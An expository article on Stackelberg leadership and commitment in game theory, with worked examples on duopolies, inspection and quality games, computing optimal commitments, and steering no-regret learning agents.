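# Commitment and Leadership in Strategic Interactions Among Learning Agents

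## The basic notions of moving first, committing and learning

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. When one party settles its behaviour first and another responds, the outcome often differs from the one they would reach by choosing at the same time. Economists call the first party the leader, the second the follower, and the arrangement a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it for firms in a market in 1934. The idea has since spread to bargaining, military deterrence and security patrols, and to computer science, where either party may be an algorithm that adjusts its behaviour with experience.

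### Games and their equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for every player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number measuring how good the outcome is for that player. In the small game below, which Garrido-Merchán uses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), one player picks a row and the other a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

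| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against a given strategy of the others. Left is the column player's best response to Up, and Right is its best response to Down. Up is the row player's best response to both columns, giving it 2 rather than 1 against Left and 4 rather than 3 against Right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has exactly one, Up and Left, with payoffs of 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. Down and Right would raise the row player's payoff to 3 and leave the column player's at 1, but the row player would then switch to Up to get 4.

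A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. For example, the row player might toss a fair coin to choose between Up and Down, which gives the column player an expected payoff of one half from either Left or Right. Some games have no equilibrium without mixing. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whoever is losing would rather switch. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half.

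In *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) describe backward induction, a technique for analysing games in which players move in turn. It consists of finding the best choice at the last moves, taking those choices as given, and working back towards the start. Suppose a newcomer decides whether to enter an established firm's market. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0. The incumbent does better by sharing once the newcomer has entered, so the newcomer expects to get 2 rather than 1 and enters.

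That game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the newcomer stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. The plan doesn't reduce the incumbent's payoff, since the incumbent never has to carry it out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The plan to fight fails this requirement because fighting is not a best response once the newcomer has entered.

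### A market with and without a leader

Two firms sell the same good, have no costs, and face a price of 12 minus their total output. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the first earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and its best response to q₂ is (12 − q₂)/2. In 1838, the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed the case where the firms choose simultaneously. Each firm's output is a best response to the other's only when both produce 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

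If the first firm chooses its output q₁ and the second sees it before choosing, the second will produce (12 − q₁)/2. The first then earns q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is highest when q₁ is 6. The follower produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 for the leader and 9 for the follower. The leader earns 2 more than it would if both firms chose simultaneously, and the follower earns 7 less.

Once the follower has settled on 3, though, the leader's best response is to cut its output to 4.5, which would raise the price to 4.5 and its profit to 20.25. A follower that foresaw this cut would not produce 3. If both firms could keep revising, each responding to the other's latest output, they would end up back at 4 and 4. If only the first firm could still revise, the second could produce 6 and count on the first to cut back to 3. So the leader's profit of 18 depends on its being unable to change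 its output of 6.

### What it takes to commit

The everyday phrase "moving first" conflates four things that are distinct in the duopoly: acting earlier, letting the other player see the action, losing the power to revise it, and saying what one intends to do.

If the first firm produces on Monday and the second produces on Tuesday without learning Monday's quantity, the order of play makes no difference and the equilibrium is still 4 and 4. A later section treats the harder case of a follower with a noisy view of Monday's quantity. If the second firm instead sees an order for 6 units that the first can still cancel, it has observed a move that does not bind the first firm. *Strategic moves and commitment*, an online text on behavioural economics, requires a commitment to be both observable and irreversible, because a player can falsely claim to have made a commitment that the opponent cannot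 observe, and a reversible commitment leaves the game unchanged.

A firm that has irrevocably produced 6 but cannot show this to its rival is worse off than if it had not tried to lead. The rival produces 4, the price drops to 2, and the firm earns 12 instead of the 16 it would have earned under ordinary simultaneous play. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) made this point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he calls a commitment that the other side cannot see "a needless surrender of flexibility".

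Game theorists call an announcement without commitment "cheap talk" because it neither binds the sender nor directly changes anyone's payoff. If the first firm says it will produce 6 and the second believes it and produces 3, the first firm will want to produce 4.5, so the second has no reason to believe the announcement. Messages are more useful when the players' interests coincide. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one player sees which of two equally likely states holds, the other has to pick the matching action, and both earn 1 for a match. A single two-valued message can raise the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. Even with these shared interests, there is another equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing and the listener ignores them.

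A player can move first in the strategic sense without physically acting early. In Schelling's example of a house sale, a buyer who visibly and irrevocably commits to paying no more than 16,000 dollars leaves the seller to accept that price or lose the sale. The buyer might commit by betting a third party a large sum that he will not pay more, though Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release him from the bet. The limit is harder to undo if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised only 16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Both sides can also make commitments that rule out a deal. If the buyer commits to 16,000 by letter while the seller's letter insisting on 19,000 is already in the post, no sale takes place.

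### Threats and promises

Schelling's general term for all this is the strategic move. A player restricts its own behaviour to change what another player expects it to do, and so influences the other's choice. The simplest kind is the unconditional commitment, which fixes an action, such as 6 units or 16,000 dollars. A threat fixes a reaction. The player binds itself to respond to a certain action in a way it would plainly prefer not to when the time came. If the player would want to respond that way anyway, Schelling suggests the word "warning". Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is usually a warning, and telling him that one will shoot is a threat.

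In the entry game, the incumbent's threat to fight is empty because sharing the market pays it 2 and fighting pays 0. Suppose it signs a contract that costs it 3 if it ever shares. Sharing is now worth −1, so fighting is the better reply to entry, and a newcomer that knows of the contract stays out. The incumbent earns 5 and never pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would also deter entry, but a smaller one would not. Schelling models commitment in this way, as a penalty that a player attaches to its own alternatives, and concludes that a player can gain by making some of its own outcomes worse and none of them better. The incumbent still moves second, but it has committed in advance to how it will respond to entry.

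Schelling rejects the view, held by some game theorists, that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the threatened party more than the party making it. The newcomer compares its own payoffs, which are 0 if it enters and faces a price war and 1 if it stays out of the market. The incumbent's losses in a price war matter only in judging whether the incumbent is really committed to fighting.

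A promise binds a player to a response that the other welcomes. Schelling prefers to define it as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. A threat often needs a promise to work. In one of Schelling's examples, the second player gets 5 if nobody commits. The threat reduces the payoff for defying it to 1, but complying would bring 0, because the threatener would then do best to take advantage. The threat therefore fails by itself. If the threatener also promises not to take advantage, complying brings 4, so the second player does. Governments that want spies to come forward face the same problem, so they promise immunity to those who do and threaten to pursue the rest relentlessly.

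Some texts use "commitment" only for the unconditional kind. In the wider sense, it covers any strategy that a player can no longer revise when the others respond, including threats and promises.

### What a player can commit to

Committing to an action changes the outcome of the small game in the table. If the row player commits to Down, the column player answers with Right, and the leader earns 3 instead of the 2 it gets at the Nash equilibrium. The leader can earn more by committing to a mixed strategy that plays Up with probability p. Right remains the column player's best response as long as p is below one half, and the leader then earns 3 + p. This payoff approaches 3.5 as p approaches one half, where the column player is indifferent and the result depends on how the tie is broken ("strong" Stackelberg equilibrium breaks it for the leader, "weak" against). Committing to Down alone secures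 1 of the 1.5 gained over the Nash equilibrium, and mixing adds the rest, so Garrido-Merchán is wrong, on his own payoffs, to write that a leader restricted to deterministic strategies captures none of this gain.

In a mixed commitment, the follower must know the odds but not see the result of the coin toss. If the column player saw the result, it would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader's average payoff from playing each action with probability one half would fall to 2.5.

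A player can also commit to a rule that makes its action depend on the other player's. Threats and promises are such rules, as is "do whatever the other player did last time" in a repeated game. The number of possible strategies grows quickly when players can make commitments. Schelling takes a game with two actions per player, lets one player commit to an action beforehand, and counts twelve strategies for that player and eight for the other. With three actions per player and conditional commitments added, he puts the number of strategies for one player above 10^100.

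A learning algorithm is also a rule, applied over many rounds. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) defines it as a map from the history of play to the next mixed strategy. The paper studies a learner that picks its algorithm once, before play begins, against an opponent that knows the algorithm and chooses its whole sequence of actions in its own interest. It calls this a Stackelberg problem "in algorithm space", with the learner as leader. The same learner may look much more like a follower when play is viewed round by round.

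### Learning agents and regret

A learning agent chooses its actions by a procedure that depends on its past experience. A well-known procedure, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for every action, raises the weight after each round according to what that action would have earned, and plays actions in proportion to their weights. To judge such procedures, researchers compare what the agent earned with what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. The difference is its regret. If the agent plays $x_t$ in round $t$, the others play $y_t$, and $u$ is the agent's payoff, then after $T$ rounds

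$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, y_t) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t).$$

Suppose that in ten rounds of the table game the row player chose Up four times and Down six times, and the column player always chose Left. The column player earned 4 but would have earned 6 by always choosing Right, so its regret is 2. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round, $R_T/T$, goes to zero whatever the other players do. Its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Blum and Mansour present such algorithms in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, and Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) describe no-regret algorithms in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* as a widely adopted way to play repeated games.

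The formula compares what the agent earned with what another action would have earned against the same $y_1, \dots, y_T$, without accounting for how the others might have responded to that action. A Stackelberg leader therefore has regret. The firm that produces 6 every round against a follower's 3 earns 18 a round, but it would have earned 20.25 by producing 4.5 against that same 3, so its regret grows by 2.25 each round. An algorithm with the no-regret guarantee could not keep producing 6 against 3 indefinitely.

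When a no-regret learner is the follower, its guarantee leads it to respond to a commitment it has not observed. Suppose the row player plays Up with probability 0.4 in every round. Left is then worth 0.4 to the learner, who is the column player, and Right is worth 0.6, so each round of Left adds 0.2 to the learner's regret. If that regret is 40 after 1,000 rounds, the learner has played Left about 200 times. As average regret shrinks, so does the share of rounds spent on Left. The learner ends up playing Right, which a follower who had seen the commitment would have chosen from the start, and the row player's average payoff approaches 3.4. The two players still choose simultaneously in each round, but because the row player's strategy never changes, past play gives the learner the information that a follower would get by observing the commitment. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025)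 states the general result that a no-regret learner's play converges to a best response against a fixed strategy.

This takes longer close to a tie. With Up at 0.49, each round of Left adds only 0.02 to the learner's regret, so the same regret of 40 allows 2,000 such rounds. At the tie itself, the guarantee does not ensure that the learner chooses the action the leader prefers. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives this caution about the usual convention of breaking ties in the leader's favour.

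When both sides learn, their relative speed can determine who leads. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study an organisation that deploys a predictive model and people who adapt to it, such as a mail provider and spammers trying to get past its filter. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammers have time to find their best response, and the provider leads. If the provider retrains every few hours and the spammers change tactics once a week, the filter will adjust to whatever they send, so they do best to choose their tactics with that adjustment in mind. The spammers then lead, even if the provider deployed its filter first. Zrnic and colleagues prove that play converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower party leads, under regularity conditions and when the two speeds are far enough apart. They give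 a practical example from ride-sharing, where drivers have coordinated to log off in large numbers, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and come back once fares had surged.

The drivers let the algorithm adapt to their behaviour, then changed it and profited while the algorithm was still reacting to conditions that no longer held. Unlike a textbook follower, which responds to the leader's strategy, a learner responds to its accumulated experience, which an opponent can shape by varying its play. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* observes that a player may profit by deliberately leading the learner into states that no repeated commitment would produce.

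## Stackelberg equilibrium and the value of commitment

When a leader commits to one strategy and the follower best responds, the leader's payoff depends only on the strategy it chose. The highest payoff the leader can get this way is the Stackelberg value, the usual benchmark for a leader's other approaches, including shaping learners.

### The quality game

A seller chooses between good and bad service, and a customer decides whether to buy. Each cell lists the seller's payoff first.

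| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Bad service | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bad service earns the seller 1 more than good service whatever the customer does, so good service is a dominated action. If the two choose simultaneously, the seller provides bad service, the customer stays away, and each gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer good service and a purchase.

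If the seller can commit to good service, the customer buys and each gets 2. The seller would never choose good service in simultaneous play, whatever it expected the customer to do, so it gains from committing only because the commitment changes the customer's reply.

The seller can do even better by providing good service just often enough that the customer buys. If it provides good service with probability p, buying is worth 2p to the customer and staying away is worth 1, so the customer is willing to buy once p reaches one half. If the customer buys, the seller earns 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, so it wants p to be as low as possible. At p = 1/2, the seller earns 2.5 and the customer gets 1, which is no more than in the Nash equilibrium, so the seller keeps the entire gain.

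Commitment can be worth far more than this. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people each claim an amount between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant gets 2 less. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. If one player commits to claiming 100, the other does best by claiming 99, and the committed player receives 97. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) derives the best mixed commitment for this game and finds that it is close to what people do in experiments, unlike the Nash equilibrium.

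### Strong and weak equilibrium

Let $x$ be the leader's mixed strategy, $y$ the follower's, and $u_L$ and $u_F$ their expected payoffs. The follower's best responses to $x$ form the set

$$BR(x) = \arg\max_{y} u_F(x, y).$$

When this set has several members, the leader's payoff depends on which one the follower picks. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment and a best response to it that together attain

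$$V^{+} = \max_{x} \; \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x, y).$$

A weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower picks the best response that is worst for the leader. The corresponding value is

$$V^{-} = \sup_{x} \; \min_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x, y).$$

*Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) traces the two notions to 1988 work by Breton and colleagues. The second formula uses a supremum, or least upper bound, because a best commitment may not exist. In the quality game, a customer who breaks ties against the seller stays away at p = 0.5, which leaves the seller with 0.5. At 0.51 the customer strictly prefers to buy and the seller earns 2.49. At 0.501 the seller earns 2.499, and it can get as close to 2.5 as it likes without reaching it. Both values are therefore 2.5, but only the strong equilibrium exists. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha,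 2026) extends this contrast to players who dislike risk, for whom an optimistic equilibrium always exists but a pessimistic one may not.

In the quality game, subgame perfection requires an indifferent customer to do what the seller prefers. The commitment can be treated as the first move of a sequential game, in which the seller picks any p from 0 to 1 and the customer's strategy specifies a reply to each p. If the customer buys only 80 per cent of the time at p = 1/2, where the customer is indifferent, the seller earns 2.1 there, less than at p = 0.51. But for every p above 1/2, the seller can earn more by choosing a p slightly closer to 1/2, so the seller has no best choice and the customer's strategy cannot be part of an equilibrium. The seller has a best choice only if the customer is certain to buy at p = 1/2. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, accepts that a Stackelberg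 mixed strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this larger game, but argues that it deserves study as a concept in its own right.

An inspection game shows how much the outcome can depend on the follower's reply. An inspector decides whether to check on someone who can comply with a rule or cheat.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

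In the simultaneous game, the inspector inspects with probability 0.1 and the other player cheats with probability 0.2, which gives the inspector an expected payoff of −2. If the inspector commits to the same inspection rate, the other player is still indifferent but now complies, and the inspector's expected payoff rises to −0.1, all of it due to inspections. Some cheating has to occur in the Nash equilibrium because an inspector who expected full compliance would stop inspecting. A committed inspector keeps inspecting at the chosen rate even when it expects full compliance. If it doesn't want to rely on an indifferent player complying, it can inspect with probability 0.11, which lowers its expected payoff to −0.11 and gives the other player an expected payoff of −1 from cheating.

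### Replies that a leader cannot induce

The argument for favourable tie-breaking relies on the leader being able to make the reply it wants the follower's only best response by slightly changing its commitment. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) call such a reply inducible in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* and identify two kinds of reply that are not inducible.

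The first is a weakly dominated reply, one that is never better for the follower than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Suppose the customer in the quality game gets 1 instead of 2 from buying good service. Buying is now as good as staying away if good service is certain, and worse otherwise. In the strong equilibrium, the seller commits to good service and the customer buys, which gives the seller a payoff of 2. But if the seller lowers p even slightly below 1, the customer stays away. If the customer also stays away at p = 1, the seller can do no better than commit to bad service and get 1. Both outcomes are subgame-perfect. The seller can also get any payoff between 1 and 2 in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the customer may buy with any probability of at least one half when good service is certain.

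The second kind is a reply that gives the follower the same payoff as another reply, whatever the leader does. For example, a customer may not care whether they pay by card or in cash, while the seller prefers cash because it avoids the card fee. No level of service will make the customer strictly prefer cash.

Both cases depend on exact coincidences between payoffs. A game without them is generic, and a game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution is generic with probability one. Von Stengel and Zamir prove that the leader's payoffs in subgame-perfect equilibrium always form an interval, and that in a generic two-player game this interval is a single point. The coincidences can still matter in practice because real payoffs often have structure. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, give the example of security games, in which a defender allocates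 patrols and an attacker picks a target. When only some patrols are feasible, the defender may be unable to make the small adjustment that would lead the attacker to pick the target the defender prefers.

Risk aversion can also prevent a leader from approaching its strong equilibrium value through small adjustments to its commitment. In an example of Sinha's, the world has two equally likely states. The leader earns 1 in the first state if the follower plays a, and 1 in the second if the follower plays b. If the follower mixes the two actions evenly, the leader gets one half in either state. If the follower plays only one action, the leader faces an even gamble between 0 and 1. It values this gamble at one quarter because it subtracts a penalty for expected shortfalls below the mean. At one commitment, the follower is indifferent between all mixtures, so it mixes evenly in the strong equilibrium.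 At every other commitment, it strictly prefers a or b, so even a small adjustment reduces the leader's value from one half to one quarter. Sinha gives two conditions that rule out such cases by ensuring that the follower's best response is unique and changes continuously with the commitment.

### Why the leader does at least as well as in simultaneous play

Von Stengel and Zamir's main theorem compares leading with simultaneous play, including play coordinated by a mediator. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what its recommendation reveals about the others' actions. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are statistically independent.

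| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability one third. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so going earns 7 and yielding earns 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding earns 4 on average and going earns 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average.

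In a generic two-player game, the theorem guarantees the leader at least as much as the same player would get in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. When the leader's equilibrium payoffs form an interval instead, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) show in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the top of the interval is at least as high as the best Nash or correlated payoff.

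The proof starts from any correlated equilibrium. Each recommendation the follower might receive implies a conditional distribution over the leader's actions, and following the recommendation is a best response to that distribution. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over these recommendations, so some recommendation gives the leader at least that average. The leader can commit to the conditional distribution for that recommendation, which makes the recommended action a best response for the follower. If the follower has other best responses, the leader can still induce the recommended one in a generic game, with an arbitrarily small loss of payoff.

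In the road example, the column driver hears "yield" with probability two thirds, in which case the row driver yields or goes with equal probability and earns 6.5 on average. With probability one third, the column driver hears "go", and the row driver yields and earns 2. The row driver's overall average is therefore 5. If the row driver instead commits to yielding or going with equal probability, the column driver yields and the row driver earns an average of 6.5. Committing to go earns the row driver 7, because the column driver again yields.

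In the road game, going while the other driver yields is already a Nash equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* proves that in a generic game, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. The follower strictly prefers its reply, so the leader could shift a little probability to another action without changing the reply. If another action did better against that reply, the shift would raise the leader's payoff, and the original commitment could not have been the best. A leader who can improve on all its Nash payoffs therefore needs a mixed strategy to get the most out of commitment. The seller's pure commitment to good service improves on Nash play, but it is not the best commitment, because the customer strictly prefers to buy and the seller can move some probability to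 bad service without changing that choice.

The theorem compares a player's payoff as leader with the same player's payoff in simultaneous play. It doesn't imply that leading is better than following, and in some games the follower does better.

### Computing the best commitment

The leader has infinitely many mixed strategies to choose from, but the follower has a finite number of actions, and one of them will always be among its best responses. In *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), Conitzer and Sandholm use this to divide the problem. For each follower action $j$, the leader asks which commitment would serve it best among those that make $j$ a best response:

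$$\max_{x} \sum_i x_i\, u_L(i,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\, u_F(i,j) \ge \sum_i x_i\, u_F(i,k) \;\text{ for every } k,$$

where the probabilities $x_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. This is a linear program, a maximisation in which the objective and all constraints are linear. Some of these programs have no solution, because no commitment makes the action in question a best response. The leader solves the rest and picks the one with the highest value.

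The quality game requires two programs, one for each buyer action. For "buy", the seller maximises 3 − p subject to 2p ≥ 1, which gives p = 0.5 and a value of 2.5. For "don't buy", the seller maximises 1 − p subject to 1 ≥ 2p, which gives p = 0 and a value of 1. The first value is larger, so the seller's best commitment is the even mixture, p = 0.5.

Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so the method can handle large two-player games. It becomes impractical when the follower may be one of several types with different payoffs and the leader knows only how likely each type is, which makes the game Bayesian. Each type picks its own reply, so the leader would need a linear program for every combination of replies. With two actions and 30 types, there are over a billion combinations. Conitzer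 and Sandholm prove that finding the leader's best commitment in such games is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no such algorithm is known. They prove the same for mixed commitments in three-player games.

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merge the separate programs into one and give it a meaning. The leader commits to a joint distribution $p_{ij}$ over its own actions $i$ and the follower's actions $j$. It draws a pair, plays its own part and recommends the other part to the follower. The program is

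$$\max_{p} \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\, u_L(i,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_{ij}\, u_F(i,j) \ge \sum_i p_{ij}\, u_F(i,k) \;\text{ for every } j \text{ and } k,$$

again with non-negative probabilities that add up to one. The constraints ensure that the follower never gains by ignoring its recommendation.

With a single follower, the leader gains nothing from varying its recommendations. If it recommends different actions at different times, it can drop whichever earns it less and always recommend the other, so the best correlated commitment is no better than the best mixed one. In the quality game, the solution is to always recommend buying and to provide good service half the time.

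A correlated equilibrium must satisfy these same constraints, and the leader must also be willing to obey. Adding the leader's constraints cannot raise the maximum, which proves the correlated part of von Stengel and Zamir's theorem for the strong equilibrium. In the quality game, the leader's constraints rule out good service, because a seller told to provide it would prefer bad service. The best correlated equilibrium therefore gives the seller 1, compared with 2.5 under commitment.

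Conitzer and Korzhyk also timed the two methods on two-player games with 50 actions per player, using 50 games from each class in a standard test-game generator. The single program was usually faster, except on random zero-sum games. Preliminary runs suggested that it loses this advantage in larger games, perhaps because it needs more memory.

### Several followers

With two or more followers, the leader's commitment leaves them with a game to play among themselves. The usual convention can be extended by assuming that they play the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader, but Conitzer and Korzhyk note that finding this equilibrium is NP-hard and that even approximating it is intractable. With correlated commitment, by contrast, the program has one set of obedience constraints for each follower and can still be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

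Recommendations also become useful in themselves. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge chooses between two open places, A and B. A lion chooses among A, B and a hiding place, and a photographer chooses among A, B and staying at home. The manager gets 1 if the lion comes into the open and 2 if it comes to her location. The lion gets 1 unless it meets a human. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for going out without finding it.

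The manager's best correlated commitment is to choose A or B by tossing a coin, send the lion to the other place and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion is safe, so it obeys. If the photographer went to either place instead, they would find the lion half the time and get 1 on average, which is no better than staying at home. The manager gets 1 every time.

Without private recommendations, the manager can get only half as much. If she randomises between A and B, the lion hides because it risks meeting her at both places. If she commits to A, the lion can safely go to B only if the photographer stays away, and the photographer will go to B if the lion is there more than half the time. At best, the lion goes to B half the time and hides the other half, and the manager earns 0.5.

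Von Stengel and Zamir warn that their theorem no longer holds with three or more players. Suppose a food van and two friends each choose between a north and a south market. The friends care only about being together, and each gets 1 if they are. The van earns 2 unless both friends are at the other market, when it earns 0. If all three choose simultaneously, the friends may agree on a market, and the van's best response is to go there and earn 2. The friends may instead each toss a coin, in which case the van misses them both a quarter of the time and earns 1.5 on average, its lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

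If the van commits first, then after any commitment it is an equilibrium for the friends to go together to either market, because neither has a reason to separate. If they always go to the market where the van is less likely to be, the van's best commitment is to choose each market with probability one half. It then earns 1, which is less than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the friends can now base their choice of market on its commitment. The small adjustment that restores the favourable reply in the two-player proof does not work here, because each friend strictly prefers to go where the other goes, whatever the van commits to.

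The van could also do as well as before if the friends picked the market it favours. The loss therefore depends on how the followers choose among their equilibria, and recent papers differ on what the leader should assume about that choice. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) has the leader plan for the worst equilibrium. A single indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing what the leader prefers, but with several followers, the equilibrium that suits the leader may be worse for all of them than another one. Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026), in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, instead include the choice of equilibrium in the leader's problem. They stress that a leader who wants a favourable equilibrium has to enforce it, since the followers will not cooperate to reach it.

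Castiglioni and colleagues model games with several leaders, who take turns deciding whether to join a common correlated commitment. Any leader who opts out becomes a follower. An agreement is stable if no leader gains by leaving. Stable agreements always exist, because the leaders can use the same correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game after any sequence of departures, so leaving changes nothing. Castiglioni and colleagues show that an agreement can also remain stable after earlier departures, but some games have no such agreement that is also efficient for the remaining leaders after every departure.

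### An optimum that sits on a tie

The best commitments in the quality game and the inspection game both leave the follower indifferent. Bulinski and colleagues show that this is typical. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that gives the leader less, and define the gap as the leader's loss from the worst such response. The gap is 2 in the quality game, where the seller's payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.5 if the indifferent customer stays away, and 9.5 in the inspection game.

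Bulinski and colleagues prove that if payoffs are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a unique best commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The proof divides the leader's mixed strategies into regions according to which follower action is a best response. Within a region the leader's payoff is linear, so its maximum lies at a corner. In the quality game, the corners are at p = 0, 0.5 and 1. A corner that is not a pure strategy lies on the border with another region, so the follower has another best response there. If the leader's payoffs are random, the probability that both responses give the leader the same payoff is zero.

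In a generic game, a pure optimum is part of a Nash equilibrium, so the instability arises whenever commitment earns the leader more than its best Nash payoff. The instability is usually not small. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is mixed with a gap of at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W.

Against a follower who optimises perfectly, the leader can avoid this instability with almost no loss of payoff. The seller can provide good service with probability 0.51 and earn 2.49 however the customer breaks ties. But staying this close to the tie requires a follower with very precise judgement, because the customer gains only 0.02 by buying. If the customer overlooks that difference and doesn't buy, the seller gets only 0.49.

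Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, allow for this imprecision directly. They assume that the follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below its best payoff, and that it picks whichever of these actions is worst for the leader. The leader chooses the commitment that gives it the highest payoff under that assumption. The definition leaves open why the follower might not choose the action the leader expects. The follower may misperceive the commitment or fail to optimise, or the leader may have misjudged the follower's payoffs.

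In the quality game, the seller has to make buying better than staying away by at least δ, so 2p − 1 ≥ δ. The robust commitment is p = (1 + δ)/2, and the seller earns 2.5 − δ/2. For δ = 0.2, it provides good service 60 per cent of the time and earns 2.4. At δ = 1, it has to provide good service every time and earns 2. Above that, no commitment can ensure that the customer buys, and the seller's guaranteed payoff drops to the 1 it gets from bad service. Guarding against errors of up to 1 reduces the seller's payoff by 0.5 but the inspector's by only 0.01, because in the inspection game the threat of losing 90 makes cheating less attractive with every extra inspection.

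Gan and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists in every game for every positive δ. An action that falls short by exactly δ doesn't count as a possible error. Without this convention, the seller could again approach a value but not reach it. Under a mild condition on the payoffs, the leader's loss relative to the strong equilibrium is at most proportional to δ when δ is small, so a leader that plans for an approximately rational follower loses only a little. But the robust commitment is harder to compute than the fragile one. Gan and colleagues prove that even a close approximation is NP-hard to find in general, and they offer an algorithm whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

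## When moving first helps, when it hurts, and what happens when players alternate

In the quantity duopoly, a firm does better by leading than by moving simultaneously or following. When firms compete on price, leading can be better than moving simultaneously but worse than following.

### Competing on quantity and on price

Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical goods, have no costs and choose prices. A firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, and its best response to p₂ is (12 + p₂)/4. If they choose simultaneously, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

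If the first firm sets its price p₁ and the second sees it before choosing its own, the second will charge (12 + p₁)/4. The leader then earns p₁(15 − 1.75p₁), which is highest when p₁ is about 4.29. The follower charges about 4.07.

| Profits | Simultaneous play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity duopoly | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Price duopoly | 32 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

Both firms gain from having a price leader, but the follower gains about eight times as much. The leader raises its price so that the follower will raise its own, and the follower takes some of the leader's customers by staying slightly cheaper.

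The two markets differ in how a firm responds to its rival. Actions are strategic substitutes if a player's best response falls when the other player's action increases, and strategic complements if it rises. Bulow and colleagues introduced the terms in 1985. For smooth profit functions, the test is the sign of

$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi_1}{\partial a_1\, \partial a_2},$$

which measures how an increase in the rival's action $a_2$ changes the extra profit from increasing one's own action $a_1$. It is −1 in the quantity duopoly and +1 in the price duopoly. The terms describe the firms' actions and not their goods, which compete for the same customers in both cases. A quantity leader expands so that its rival will contract, which hurts the rival. A price leader wants its rival to charge more, and it has to raise its own price to bring this about, which helps the rival.

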